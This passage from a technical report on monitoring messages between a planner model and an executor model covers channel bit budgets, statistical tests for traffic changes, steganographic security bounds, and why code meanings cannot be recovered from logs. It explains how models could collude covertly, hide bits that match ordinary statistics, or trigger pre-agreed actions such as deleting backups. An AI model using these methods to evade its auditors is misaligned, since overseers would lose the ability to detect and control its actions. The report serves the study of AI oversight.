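| 64 hidden states | 4.2 million bits | 5.2 gigabytes | 3 days |
| KV cache for 64 positions | 75.5 million bits | 94 gigabytes | 4 hours |

Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of data. The limit holds whatever the symbols mean, even if the two models have a private language and the sender is much more capable than the auditor. It doesn't require access to either model's weights, but the gateway must enforce it on every connection between the models. Timing, length and order can also carry extra bits that the table leaves out.

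The hidden-state row shows what an auditor loses without a tight cap. If 64 vectors really held 311,000 bits, sending the weights would take 41 days, but the auditor could guarantee only that it would take at least three. For tokens, the auditor can get the guarantee by counting, without testing what the receiver can decode.

### What a budget doesn't prevent

A budget that protects 16 gigabytes of weights can still let a small secret through. A 256-bit encryption key fits into one message of 64 codes. If the models have agreed on meanings in advance, a single bit can trigger an action, with 0 meaning "carry on" and 1 meaning "delete the backups". The executor already has the plan, so its details don't count against the budget. Ten bits can select one of 1,024 such plans.

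Rinberg and colleagues also tested how much ten bits could help with a task. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The stronger Claude Opus, which was given the correct solution, answered them, and Haiku revised its work. Only the ten answers had to cross the channel, because a copy of Haiku could regenerate the questions. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku now solved 23 to 72 percent in the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones.

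The headline range exaggerates how much the ten bits helped, because much of that improvement didn't come from them. Haiku recovered 19.1 percent of such problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it answered its own questions, and 23.3 percent when Opus answered them. On algebra, Haiku did slightly better with its own answers. But the ten bits helped a good deal on geometry, where Opus's answers raised the figure from 28.1 to 37.3 percent.

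Small amounts also add up. A planner that hid one bit in each of its 10,000 daily messages would send 1,250 bytes a day, enough for 39 encryption keys. If 1,000 planners each had the English budget in the table, together they could send out the 16 gigabytes in 12 days. An auditor therefore has to set a budget that covers the whole system for as long as the secret matters.

### Putting a cap on vectors

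A gateway can also lower the limit on a vector channel by rounding each vector before the executor receives it. Developers already round KV caches to save memory. *Minima-KV* (2026) halves Qwen3.6-27B's cache by using 8 bits per number, and *RateQuant* (2026) cuts Qwen3-32B's to a quarter by using an average of 4. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) stores the cache of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as discrete symbols in one thirty-second of the space. At that size, 64 positions still take 1.8 million bits, over 1,600 times the limit for English.

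Rounding each number in a vector separately can't close this gap, because there are so many numbers. If the gateway kept only the sign of each number in the planner's hidden states, a message could still carry 262,144 bits. To match the limit for English, the gateway would have to round each whole vector to one of about 150,000 codebook entries, and the executor would then receive discrete codes.

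Adding noise caps the channel while leaving the vectors continuous. Claude Shannon's formula for a channel with random, normally distributed noise gives the most each number can carry:

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

P is the average square of the signal, which the gateway must also limit, and N is the average square of the noise. When the two are equal, each number carries at most half a bit and the message at most 131,072 bits. To reduce the limit to 17.2 bits per vector, N must be about 170 times P. That would probably ruin honest messages too. When Peng and colleagues replaced their vectors with pure noise, the average score on five benchmarks fell from 82.4 to 48.8 percent. The gateway would also have to keep its random numbers secret, because an executor that could predict the noise could subtract it.

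## What frequency statistics can reveal in theory

A cap on bits applies equally to an honest planner and a dishonest one. An auditor who has only the log can look for a difference by checking whether the planner's symbols still occur as often as they used to. A change could mean that the planner has a new task, that someone has replaced the model, or that its messages now carry extra information. Statisticians have worked out how much data it takes to detect a change of a given size. There are also proofs that a sender can pass on extra information without changing the statistics at all.

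### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

The auditor starts with a baseline q, which gives the probability of each of the k symbols in ordinary traffic. New messages come from an unknown distribution p. The null hypothesis is that p equals q, and the alternative is that they differ by at least some amount ε. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

d(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the planner used to write all 64 codes equally often, and now writes half of them 20 percent more often and the other half 20 percent less often. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.1.

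Any two samples differ a little by chance, so the auditor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) sets it by choosing a false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The auditor scores a set of innocent episodes and uses the score that only that fraction of them exceeds. If the planner sends 10,000 messages a day and the auditor tests each separately, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about ten false alarms a day. Pooling many messages into one test reduces the number of alarms and makes small changes easier to detect.

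### How many symbols a test needs

With a known baseline, the auditor needs on the order of √k/ε² independent samples. This result was already standard when Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, worked out how the number grows as the auditor demands a smaller chance of error, δ:

m ≈ (1/ε²) × (√(k ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ))

By this formula, going from an error rate of one in three to one in 1,000 takes roughly three times as many samples.

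Because of the square root, an auditor can test a distribution with fewer samples than it has symbols. An early test of whether symbols are equally likely counts matches between positions. If the planner uses all 64 codes equally, any two positions match with probability 1/64. If it has stopped using half of them and uses the rest equally, the probability is 1/32. A sample of m symbols contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so for k symbols, matches start to appear once m is around √k. In a smaller sample, the symbols are probably all different in both cases, so no test can tell the cases apart.

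Building the baseline takes much more data than testing against it. Estimating the whole distribution to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 per symbol, which matches the earlier benchmark for a useful frequency table. The auditor can instead compare an old log with a new one, without an accurate table of either. This takes the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) samples from each log, according to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021).

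The table uses ε = 0.1 and leaves out constant factors, so only large differences between its figures mean anything.

| What the auditor counts | Possible values | Samples with a known baseline | Samples from each of two logs | Samples to build the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single codes | 64 | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Pairs of codes | 4,096 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 410,000 |
| Triples of codes | 262,144 | 51,000 | 88,000 | 26 million |
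| Single English tokens | 150,000 | 39,000 | 61,000 | 15 million |
| Pairs of English tokens | 22.5 billion | 15 million | 170 million | 2.25 trillion |
| Triples of English tokens | 3.4 quadrillion | 5.8 billion | 485 billion | 340 quadrillion |

At 10,000 messages a day, the planner writes enough codes for the first test in about two minutes, and enough English tokens for the corresponding test in an hour and a half. A 64-position message contains only 32 separate pairs, so testing English pairs takes 47 days with a known baseline. Without a known baseline, each log must cover about a year and a half. Testing English triples takes 76 years even with a known baseline, so pairs are about the practical limit of tabulation for English. The limit is higher for codes, since runs of five take about a month and runs of six about nine months.

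The test needs somewhat fewer tokens for English because English tokens are not equally common. For a known baseline, Canonne and colleagues give a version of the result that replaces √k with (Σᵢ qᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2), which equals √k if all symbols are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. If a token's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of English words, this value would be about 160 instead of 387 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and the test would take 16,000 tokens instead of 39,000.

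An auditor can't practically tabulate whole messages but can still compare them in part. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) wanted to check whether companies that sell access to a model are really running that model. They point out that a test based on identical completions may find no duplicates in a small sample. Their preferred test counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, and it often worked with about ten completions per prompt. Because this is mathematically equivalent to comparing token frequencies at each position separately, the test can't detect a change in which tokens occur together if the frequencies at every position stay the same.

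### Dependent symbols and shifting baselines

The sample sizes in the table assume that the symbols in a message are drawn independently, but they are not. For example, the word "kitchen" is far more likely than usual after "Search the". If the planner always wrote each code twice, a message of 64 codes would contain only 32 independent draws, and a test that counts matches could raise an alarm about normal repetition.

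Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, studied the simplest kind of dependence, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Their test checks that every symbol turns up about as often as it should, and then tests separately what follows each one. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs a sequence of length

(1/π) × max(√k/ε², t)

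where π is the baseline frequency of the rarest symbol and t is the number of steps the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. If the 64 codes are equally common and t is small, this comes to about 51,000 symbols instead of 800. If the rarest code appears once in 10,000 positions, it comes to 8 million.

A language model's next token depends on the entire text before it, so even this is too simple. The auditor can instead take a single position from each message, such as the first code. If the messages are independent of one another, so are these codes, and 800 messages are enough to test them. But the auditor then ignores 63 of every 64 symbols, so they will miss a planner that behaves differently only later in its messages.

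Canonne and colleagues note that nobody knows a real distribution exactly, so a test for exact equality with the baseline will eventually reject harmless traffic. They analyze tests that tolerate a small distance and raise an alarm at a larger one. If the auditor wants to accept anything within 0.05 of the baseline and reject anything beyond 0.1, the required sample is on the order of k/(ε² ln k), where ε is the larger distance. This is about 1,500 instead of 800 for the codes, and about 1.3 million instead of 39,000 for English tokens. A small vocabulary therefore helps much more when the auditor has only an approximate baseline.

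Some harmless differences are larger than an auditor might expect. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), copies of the same model running on different inference software can differ enough to produce false test results. A new task can change the frequencies even more. If the planner moves from household chores to mathematics, more data will only make the auditor more certain that something has changed. Ghanem's design helps by comparing each message with a baseline for its own context. But each context then needs its own data, and there is none for a new kind of task.

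An auditor who has the planner's weights doesn't need frequency tables, because the planner's own probabilities already account for the prompt and earlier tokens. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test, by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the test takes one completion from the model under test and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then measures how highly the copy ranks the tested tokens. If both models draw from the same distribution, the rank statistics should be uniform. The test works for codes as well as English if the auditor also has the prompts.

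### Testing vectors without a table

An auditor can compare two logs of stored hidden states without a frequency table, because vectors have averages and distances, which arbitrary codes lack. With a frequency table, the √k formula would require at least 2^32,768 samples, since a stored hidden state can take 2^65,536 forms.

The simplest comparison is between means. After 1,000 independent hidden states, the auditor will typically know the mean of each of their 4,096 numbers to within about 3 percent of that number's standard deviation. Some changes leave the means the same but alter how much the numbers vary or which ones rise and fall together, which the covariance matrix describes. This matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the auditor needs at least 4,097 hidden states, or 65 messages, for an estimate that covers every direction.

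The auditor can also project each vector onto a fixed direction to get a single number, then sort these numbers into 64 bins. Testing the bins takes the same 800 independent samples as testing the 64 codes. But a change at right angles to the chosen direction does not affect the bins, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a few projections can miss many possible changes.

A kernel two-sample test uses the whole vector. A kernel k(x, y) is a score for how similar two items are, such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), which falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The width s determines what counts as close. The test compares similarity within each log with similarity between the two logs:

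MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. x and x′ come from the first log, y and y′ come from the second, and E is an average. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) defines the test for vectors of any length, so the test doesn't require a codebook. For a suitable kernel, including the one above, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

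Comparing code counts is a special case of MMD. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares how AI agents choose among tools, uses a kernel that equals 1 for identical symbols and 0 for different ones, so MMD² becomes the sum of the squared differences between two frequency tables. With vectors, the auditor can use a more informative kernel that counts two nearby vectors as similar even if neither occurs again. With codes such as 17 and 18, the auditor can't judge similarity this way without knowing what the codes do.

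An auditor can test either codes or vectors for unusual traffic, but can rule out a change of a given size only in the codes. About 800 independent samples are enough to detect any shift of 0.1 from a known baseline, whichever codes it affects. A kernel test can eventually detect any difference between two distributions of vectors, but no practical number of samples covers every case, because a sender could put the difference in the last bits of each number, where it would barely affect the test's similarity scores.

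### Changes that leave no statistical trace

These tests depend on the new distribution being different from the old one. A sender engaged in hidden signalling, which means passing information through messages that look ordinary to outsiders, tries to keep the two the same. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring its success by relative entropy. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, state his criterion in terms of P₀, the distribution of ordinary messages, and P₁, the distribution of altered ones:

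D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(z) ln(P₁(z)/P₀(z))

The sum runs over all possible messages z. If an auditor receives one message that is equally likely to be ordinary or altered, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½d(P₁, P₀), where d is the total variation distance. By a standard inequality, d is at most √(D/2), so a small relative entropy D limits the accuracy of every detector.

In the earlier example, where half the codes became 20 percent more common and half 20 percent less, D is about 0.02 per code and the best accuracy on a single code is 55 percent. For independent codes, the relative entropies add up. A message of 64 has a D of about 1.3, which limits accuracy to 90 percent, and after about 100 codes the bound no longer rules out perfect detection. So a sender that is only slightly off will probably be caught in a long log. (An auditor who knows exactly which codes became more common needs far fewer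 than 800 samples. The factor of √k is the price of not knowing what change to look for.)

If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and the auditor's accuracy is exactly 50 percent, the same as guessing. Collecting more messages doesn't help if the whole sequence has its ordinary distribution. A better statistic doesn't help either, because any statistic has the same distribution in both cases.

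Such messages can still carry extra information, because a planner normally has many acceptable ways to write a message and picks among them at random. If the planner and executor share a secret, the planner can use this choice to send the executor information while the choice looks just as random to everyone else. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that language models allow this with perfect security. It also gives a version of the bound for an auditor who has to pick the altered message out of a pair. The auditor's chance of success is at most ½ + √(D/2), and exactly ½ when D is zero.

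The result depends on several assumptions:

- The two models share a secret that the auditor doesn't have. Being copies of the same model isn't enough if the auditor also has the weights, but a private instruction could be.
- Ordinary messages involve some randomness. The planner can't hide more bits in a message than its ordinary entropy, which was 100 to 200 bits for the 64 English tokens in the earlier estimate. *DiFR* notes that knowing the random seed makes a model's output nearly deterministic, which would leave little room for a hidden choice.
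- The sender can match the ordinary distribution exactly. A small mismatch in each message adds up over time.
- The auditor looks only at the messages. The theorem doesn't cover evidence from how the executor behaves, or from the planner's internal computation.

None of these assumptions is specific to words or codes, so the same argument applies to vectors if they ordinarily contain enough randomness. A finite vocabulary lets an auditor measure frequencies more accurately, but this does not help if the frequencies match what the auditor expects.

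The theorem limits what detectors can find, so normal frequencies are not proof that nothing is hidden. It does not measure how often models signal in secret. Perfectly secure methods exist, but a model would have to acquire one, share a secret with its partner and carry out the method without mistakes. Anwar and colleagues describe the hidden-signalling abilities of current models as only nascent. A frequency test can still catch careless senders, as well as many changes unrelated to secrecy.

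A more ordinary difficulty is obtaining the baseline. Anwar and colleagues call this circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires a way to recognize them. The 64 codes have the same problem. If the planner has been passing on something it shouldn't since the first logged message, the baseline includes those messages, and the test will find nothing unusual.

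### Defining hidden signalling by what the receiver gains

Anwar and colleagues suggest a definition that doesn't need a baseline. It compares the receiver with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the private convention. The auditor chooses a task and measures how much the message improves each model's performance. The difference is the steganographic gap:

Δ = I_receiver − I_Sentinel

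Suppose the executor finds the mug in 50 percent of trials without the planner's message and 80 percent with it, while the Sentinel improves from 50 to 60 percent. The gap is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Dividing this by the executor's 30-point improvement gives a normalized gap of two-thirds, the share of the message's usefulness that the Sentinel can't access. The gap can be positive even when D is zero, because it depends on how the models use the message, not on how common the message is. The auditor must be able to run the receiver to measure the gap.

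Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, a message can carry hidden information that produces no gap on those tasks but does produce one on another. A message can also be useful only when combined with a fact that the auditor left out of the test. Conversely, a Sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce a positive gap even when nothing is hidden.

The definition also has a problem when the channel uses arbitrary codes. A Sentinel that has never learned the 64 codes gains nothing from them, so any message that helps the executor has a normalized gap of 1, even if it only gives the mug's location. The same is true of vectors that the Sentinel can't interpret. In English, the gap can separate a private meaning from the ordinary one that any capable reader would understand, but the codes have no ordinary meaning to compare with. A large gap therefore shows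 only that the Sentinel doesn't know the code, which the auditor already knew.

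## Why symbol counts do not fix meaning

A Sentinel that doesn't know what the 64 codes mean can't find out by counting them, however long the log is. It can compute how often each code occurs, which codes tend to follow it, and how predictable the whole stream is. But the planner and executor would produce the same pattern of numbers if they had swapped the codes around.

### Swapping the labels

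Suppose the planner sends the executor one of four codes to indicate which room to search for the mug. The table shows two systems that do this.

| Room | How often the mug is there | Code in system A | Code in system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hall | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1/8 | 3 | 4 |
| Garage | 1/8 | 4 | 2 |

System B relabels every code and changes the executor's table to match, so the executor still goes to the right room every time. The log 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4 in system A becomes 3, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2 in system B. In the long run, both logs have one code that makes up half the stream, one that makes up a quarter and two that make up an eighth each. The entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol in both.

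The same is true of statistics over longer stretches. If π is the relabelling, then for any sequence of codes

p_B(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) = p_A(x₁, …, xₙ)

So anything an auditor computes from these probabilities, such as how much one symbol reveals about the next, has the same value in both systems. The ordinary correlation between the code numbers can change, but those numbers are arbitrary labels. For the 64 codes, a developer could make the swap by reordering the codes' rows in both models' embedding tables and output matrices, which would leave both models' computation unchanged.

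*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem for models that learn to communicate. Permuting the channel's symbols and adapting the receiver to match leaves the rewards unchanged, so separate training runs end in different codes, and a receiver from one run can't interpret messages from a sender trained in another.

There are 24 ways to pair four codes with four rooms. An auditor with only the log can't rule out any of them, because for each pairing, some pattern of where the mug is kept would produce the same log. If the auditor learns how often the mug is in each room, they can match the most common code with the kitchen and the second most common with the hall. Two pairings remain, because the mug is in the bedroom and the garage equally often. If it were in all four rooms equally often, all 24 would remain.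 To identify the right pairing, the auditor needs to know something outside the stream, such as where the mug was when the planner wrote a code, or where the executor went after reading it.

Bullard and colleagues used outside facts of this kind to let separately trained models understand each other. Their sender was a robot that communicated by moving. Some movements took more energy than others, and some meanings were more common than others. The best code uses the movements that take the least energy for the most common meanings, and a receiver can work out this code without having trained with the sender. Movements that take equal energy stay ambiguous. The 64 codes each take up one position, so they all take the same effort to send, and an auditor can't use effort to tell them apart. Even if the code frequencies in an invented language follow the same power law as English word frequencies,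 this doesn't show which code corresponds to which word.

### Meaning as a convention

David Lewis's account of meaning explains why the log isn't enough. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) presents it with Lewis's example of the lanterns that warned Paul Revere how the British army was coming. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the army came by land and two if it came by sea. The sexton's rule maps states of the world to signs, and Revere's rule maps signs to actions. Together, the rules match the right defense to each invasion, and neither person can do better by changing only their own rule.

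One lantern for sea and two for land would have worked just as well if both sender and receiver had adopted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's definition of a convention requires such an alternative, an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did.

Lewis assumed that the people signalling are rational and know a lot about each other, which would make his account a poor fit for the planner and executor. But Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain that the philosopher Brian Skyrms later dropped these assumptions and showed that natural selection can produce the same kind of signalling, as can trial-and-error learning.

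On this account, a code's meaning depends on the rules the sender and receiver follow, but the log contains only the codes they exchange. A planner that ignored the mug and drew codes at random with the same frequencies could produce an identical log, though its codes would carry no information about the mug. The executor might also respond to codes 17 and 40 in the same way, so that sending one rather than the other would not change what it does.

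Philosophers have criticized nearly every part of Lewis's definition. Tyler Burge, for example, objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. His objection doesn't affect the argument about relabelling, which requires only that another assignment of codes would have worked.

### Solving a substitution cipher

The obvious objection is that people can solve substitution ciphers. Such a cipher relabels the alphabet by replacing each letter with another, yet a patient reader can recover the original from the enciphered text alone.

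Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), explained how this is possible. Intercepting such a message reveals only its pattern of repetitions. In the 13-symbol string that Ramji and colleagues' model wrote about the car, the one repeated symbol is F, in third and last place. By itself, the string shows only that the message has the same item in those two places and no other repetition. But if the original is in English, very few long messages with a given pattern make any sense. The amount of text needed to leave only one plausible solution is the unicity distance:

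N ≈ H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits, and D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how many fewer bits of information each symbol carries than it would in a random string. There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, so H(K) is about 88 bits. Shannon's figure for D in English is about 2.3 bits per letter, and dividing H(K) by D gives 38 letters. Short texts don't use the whole alphabet, so they don't require the whole key. After correcting for this, Shannon estimated about 27 letters, and experience with real ciphers put the number between 20 and 30.

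The formula also implies that renumbering Qwen3's tokens would not hide English for long. A key for 150,000 tokens takes about 2.4 million bits to specify, and English has around 15 bits of redundancy per token. About 160,000 tokens, or 2,500 of the planner's messages, should therefore be enough in principle to determine the key, although many rare tokens wouldn't have appeared by then.

If the 64 codes were a relabelling of a 64-symbol language that the auditor already knew, the key would take 296 bits, and two messages would be enough to find it at a redundancy of 3 bits per symbol. But nobody knows such a language. The auditor can measure the stream's redundancy, since relabelling doesn't change it, but solving the cipher requires knowing which original messages are likely. Shannon gave the example of an intercepted communication between Martian invaders, where any estimate of those probabilities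 would be practically meaningless. The auditor of the 64 codes is slightly better placed, since they probably know what task the models are doing.

Shannon also warned against solutions based on less text than the unicity distance, because the analyst may have read the solution into the material. An auditor could easily fit a story about a car to 13 unknown symbols, but many other stories would fit equally well.

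Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained a model to work from patterns alone. They gave every character a new random vector in each text, so the model couldn't learn anything about particular characters. It treats "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke", which are relabellings of each other, as equally likely. They then gave it enciphered English and trained a small network to read the original letters from its hidden states. By the end of a 512-character text, the recovered key was 99.6 percent correct on average. The model didn't need to know the labels, but it had already learned from a huge collection of text how English characters combine. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it caught up with an ordinary model's predictions much more slowly, since few tokens repeat in such a short text.

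### Translating without a dictionary

An invented code may not be a human language with different symbols, so an auditor would have to translate it. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied when translation is possible without any example translations. Their motivating case was sperm whale communication, and they assumed nothing about its structure.

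Their method needs a set of candidate translators and a prior that scores how plausible a translation is. A language model can provide the prior. GPT-3, for example, assigned over 1,000 times higher probability to a calf nursing from its mother than from its father. The method tries each candidate on all the recorded messages and keeps the one whose translations are most plausible. The correct translator must be among the candidates, and the prior must not rule out anything the whales really say.

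Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. A reader can translate them without a dictionary, but only by knowing the food chain. One sentence is "bwytaodd siarc siarc". A reader who knows that sharks eat sharks, and that no other animal in the example eats its own kind, can infer that "siarc" means "shark". The other Welsh words follow from what sharks eat and what eats herring.

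They prove bounds on the error for two simplified kinds of language. In the first, sentences describe relations like those between predators and prey. Part of the possible error shrinks as the translator sees more sentences, but another part doesn't, because different words can have the same pattern of relations. That part is smaller when each item has more relations and when the relations described in the two languages match more closely. A complex language is therefore easier to translate in this model than a simple one.

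The second kind of language has no structure, but some texts are nonsense in both languages. The share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is then at most

(6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)

where α is the share of texts that are nonsense, m is the number of messages, |T| is the number of texts the source language could express before the nonsense is removed, |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose the auditor knows that each of the 64 codes has one of 64 known meanings, so |Θ| is 64!. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and |T| is very large, about 254,000 messages guarantee an error of at most 5 percent. The planner sends that many in 25 days. If each pair of codes has its own meaning, the number rises to 36 million, or about ten years of messages. Fewer may be enough in practice, since these are upper limits, but finding the best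 translator among so many could take an impractical amount of computation.

The auditor may lack a suitable list of meanings, which is their main difficulty. A code might represent a partial result in the planner's computation that has no English name. Goldwasser and colleagues expect the same difficulty with whales, which sense their surroundings with sonar, and suggest that a translator may have to write "something about echolocation". They also point out that two speakers could both find a conversation natural even if their translator was faulty. Fluent English that fits the planner's task is therefore weak evidence that the auditor has translated the codes correctly.

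### What vectors add

As bare numbers, codes 17 and 18 are no more alike than codes 17 and 50. Tucker, Li and colleagues make this point in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) about one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the symbol's own position and a 0 everywhere else, so any two are equally far apart. They instead let models learn a vector for each symbol. In one task, a speaker told a listener which of nine landmarks, arranged in three groups, to go to. Over a noisy channel, the models learned similar vectors for landmarks in the same group, so that mistakes would usually send the listener somewhere nearby.

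Planer and Godfrey-Smith call a set of signs nominal if the receiver doesn't use relations between them, and organized if it does. Their example of an organized system is an alarm call that gets louder as a predator gets closer. Bare code numbers are nominal, while the vectors for the nine landmarks are organized. If someone shuffled those vectors among the landmarks, neighboring landmarks would no longer have similar vectors, and an auditor with a map could notice the change.

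Tucker and colleagues also tested whether people could use this structure. They trained models to communicate about ten types of animal and vehicle, then showed people a plot of the symbols' vectors with eight labelled in English. Participants had to decide whether a ninth symbol referred to a picture of an animal or one of a vehicle. They were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With one-hot vectors, the ninth symbol would have been equally far from all eight labelled symbols. But the participants needed those labels, and an auditor of the 64 codes starts without any.

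Geometry alone doesn't fix meaning either. If the planner rotated all its vectors and the executor rotated them back, communication would continue as before and every distance and angle between vectors would stay the same. So an auditor needs outside knowledge for vectors too, but has the advantage that other models' vectors can provide it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that some models trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof requires that the pairs of inputs each model learns to treat as alike correspond to the same states of the world.

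Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that such a match is possible in practice for text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarize a passage. Their system, vec2vec, learns to convert a collection of vectors from an unknown model into the format of a known one, without being given the same passage in both formats. It is trained to produce output that resembles the known model's vectors, to preserve the distances between the vectors it converts, and to recover the original vector after converting it there and back. When they tested it on text like its training data, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the converted one 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. They could extract some information about up to 80 percent of a set of company emails from the converted vectors alone.

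For an auditor, the method is limited by its assumption that the vectors represent text in a known language. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1 percent for some pairs of models. The method also needs many vectors. One pair reached 81 percent accuracy with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model but only 1 percent with 10,000.

These embeddings came from models built to give similar texts similar vectors, and hidden states may be harder to match. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity, where the same items are neighbors, from alignment, where two representations also use the same directions. For translated sentences in multilingual models, similarity is greatest in the middle layers and weaker near the input and output. Du and colleagues' system takes its messages from the last layer. If the planner is an unmodified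 copy of Qwen3-8B, an auditor may not need to match representations between models, because they can run their own sentences through the public model and compare the hidden states directly.

An auditor can also derive a geometry for bare codes by treating two codes as similar if they occur in similar contexts. Researchers have matched word vectors between human languages without a dictionary, although Jha and colleagues note that this work typically relied on overlapping vocabularies. But relabelling leaves this geometry unchanged, so the auditor again needs a related language to compare it with. The auditor also needs a long log to build the geometry, but can measure the distance between two vectors as soon as both have arrived.

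An auditor can't learn more from bare codes than from the vectors they stand for. Suppose the planner sent the embedding rows for its 64 codes instead of the code numbers. The auditor could recover the code stream, up to a relabelling, by numbering each distinct vector in order of appearance, and would also have the distances between the vectors. An auditor with only the code numbers can't recover the vectors.

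An auditor with the embedding table can look up code 17 and get the same 4,096 numbers that the executor takes in, so the auditor has the same information as if the planner had sent that row. The table doesn't show the hidden state from which the planner chose code 17 or what the executor's later layers do with the row. The auditor would have to investigate the executor's processing as they would for any other vector, perhaps with a probe or decoder. The table's 64 rows are probably far too few to match to a known model by their geometry alone, given that vec2vec mostly failed with 10,000.

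## Exact logging and replay, measured on inference systems

An auditor who can't tell what the planner's codes mean may still be able to record them exactly and rerun the planner to check that it wrote them. Researchers have tested both on inference systems, the software and hardware that run trained models. Much of what they found also applies to vectors.

### Storing the messages

Each of Qwen3's token IDs fits in three bytes, so the planner's English message takes 192 bytes. The table shows how much storage each kind of message needs if the planner sends 10,000 a day.

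| Message | One message | One year |
|---|---|---|
| 64 codes | 48 bytes | 175 megabytes |
| 64 English tokens | 192 bytes | 700 megabytes |
| 64 hidden states | 0.5 megabytes | 1.9 terabytes |
| KV cache for 64 positions | 9.4 megabytes | 34 terabytes |

A few hard drives could hold a year of one planner's caches, so an operator could log the vectors. But a year of caches from 1,000 planners would take up 34 petabytes, while the English tokens would still fit on one drive. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep the tokens and discard the vectors.

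### Text logs and token logs

A log of the English text may not show which tokens the model wrote, because many token sequences can spell the same text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. A tokenizer always picks the same sequence for a given text, but a model that writes one token at a time may pick another. For example, it may write "no" and then "body" where the tokenizer would use the single token "nobody".

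Yan and Murawaki (2025) measured how often this happens in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*. They generated 1,000 texts of each of several lengths with three models, ran each text back through the model's tokenizer, and compared the result with the original tokens. The tokens differed in 5 to 11 percent of 50-token texts and 34 to 66 percent of 400-token texts. Typically under half a percent of all tokens were mismatched, but longer texts are more likely to contain one. Llama 2, the model they tested in English, had mismatches in 8.1 percent of texts at 50 tokens and 17.7 percent at 100. Some of these came from markers for the start or end of a text rather than ordinary words. If the planner had similar rates, retokenizing a text log would give the wrong tokens for roughly one in ten of its messages.

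The unusual sequences matter because models don't treat them quite like the usual ones. Zheng and colleagues split the text of 20 benchmarks into random smaller tokens. Three models trained to follow instructions kept 73 to 93 percent of their normal performance, although none had been trained on such input. Models not trained to follow instructions produced nonsense. A different split can also improve performance. When the researchers grouped the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1's score on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

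Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked for the same effect in hidden states. They gave a model programming problems with the same characters split into tokens in different ways, and measured how far the hidden state at the last position moved. The shift shrank during training in most layers but never disappeared, and in the final layer it grew. Some of the splits also led the model to solve problems that it had failed with the usual split.

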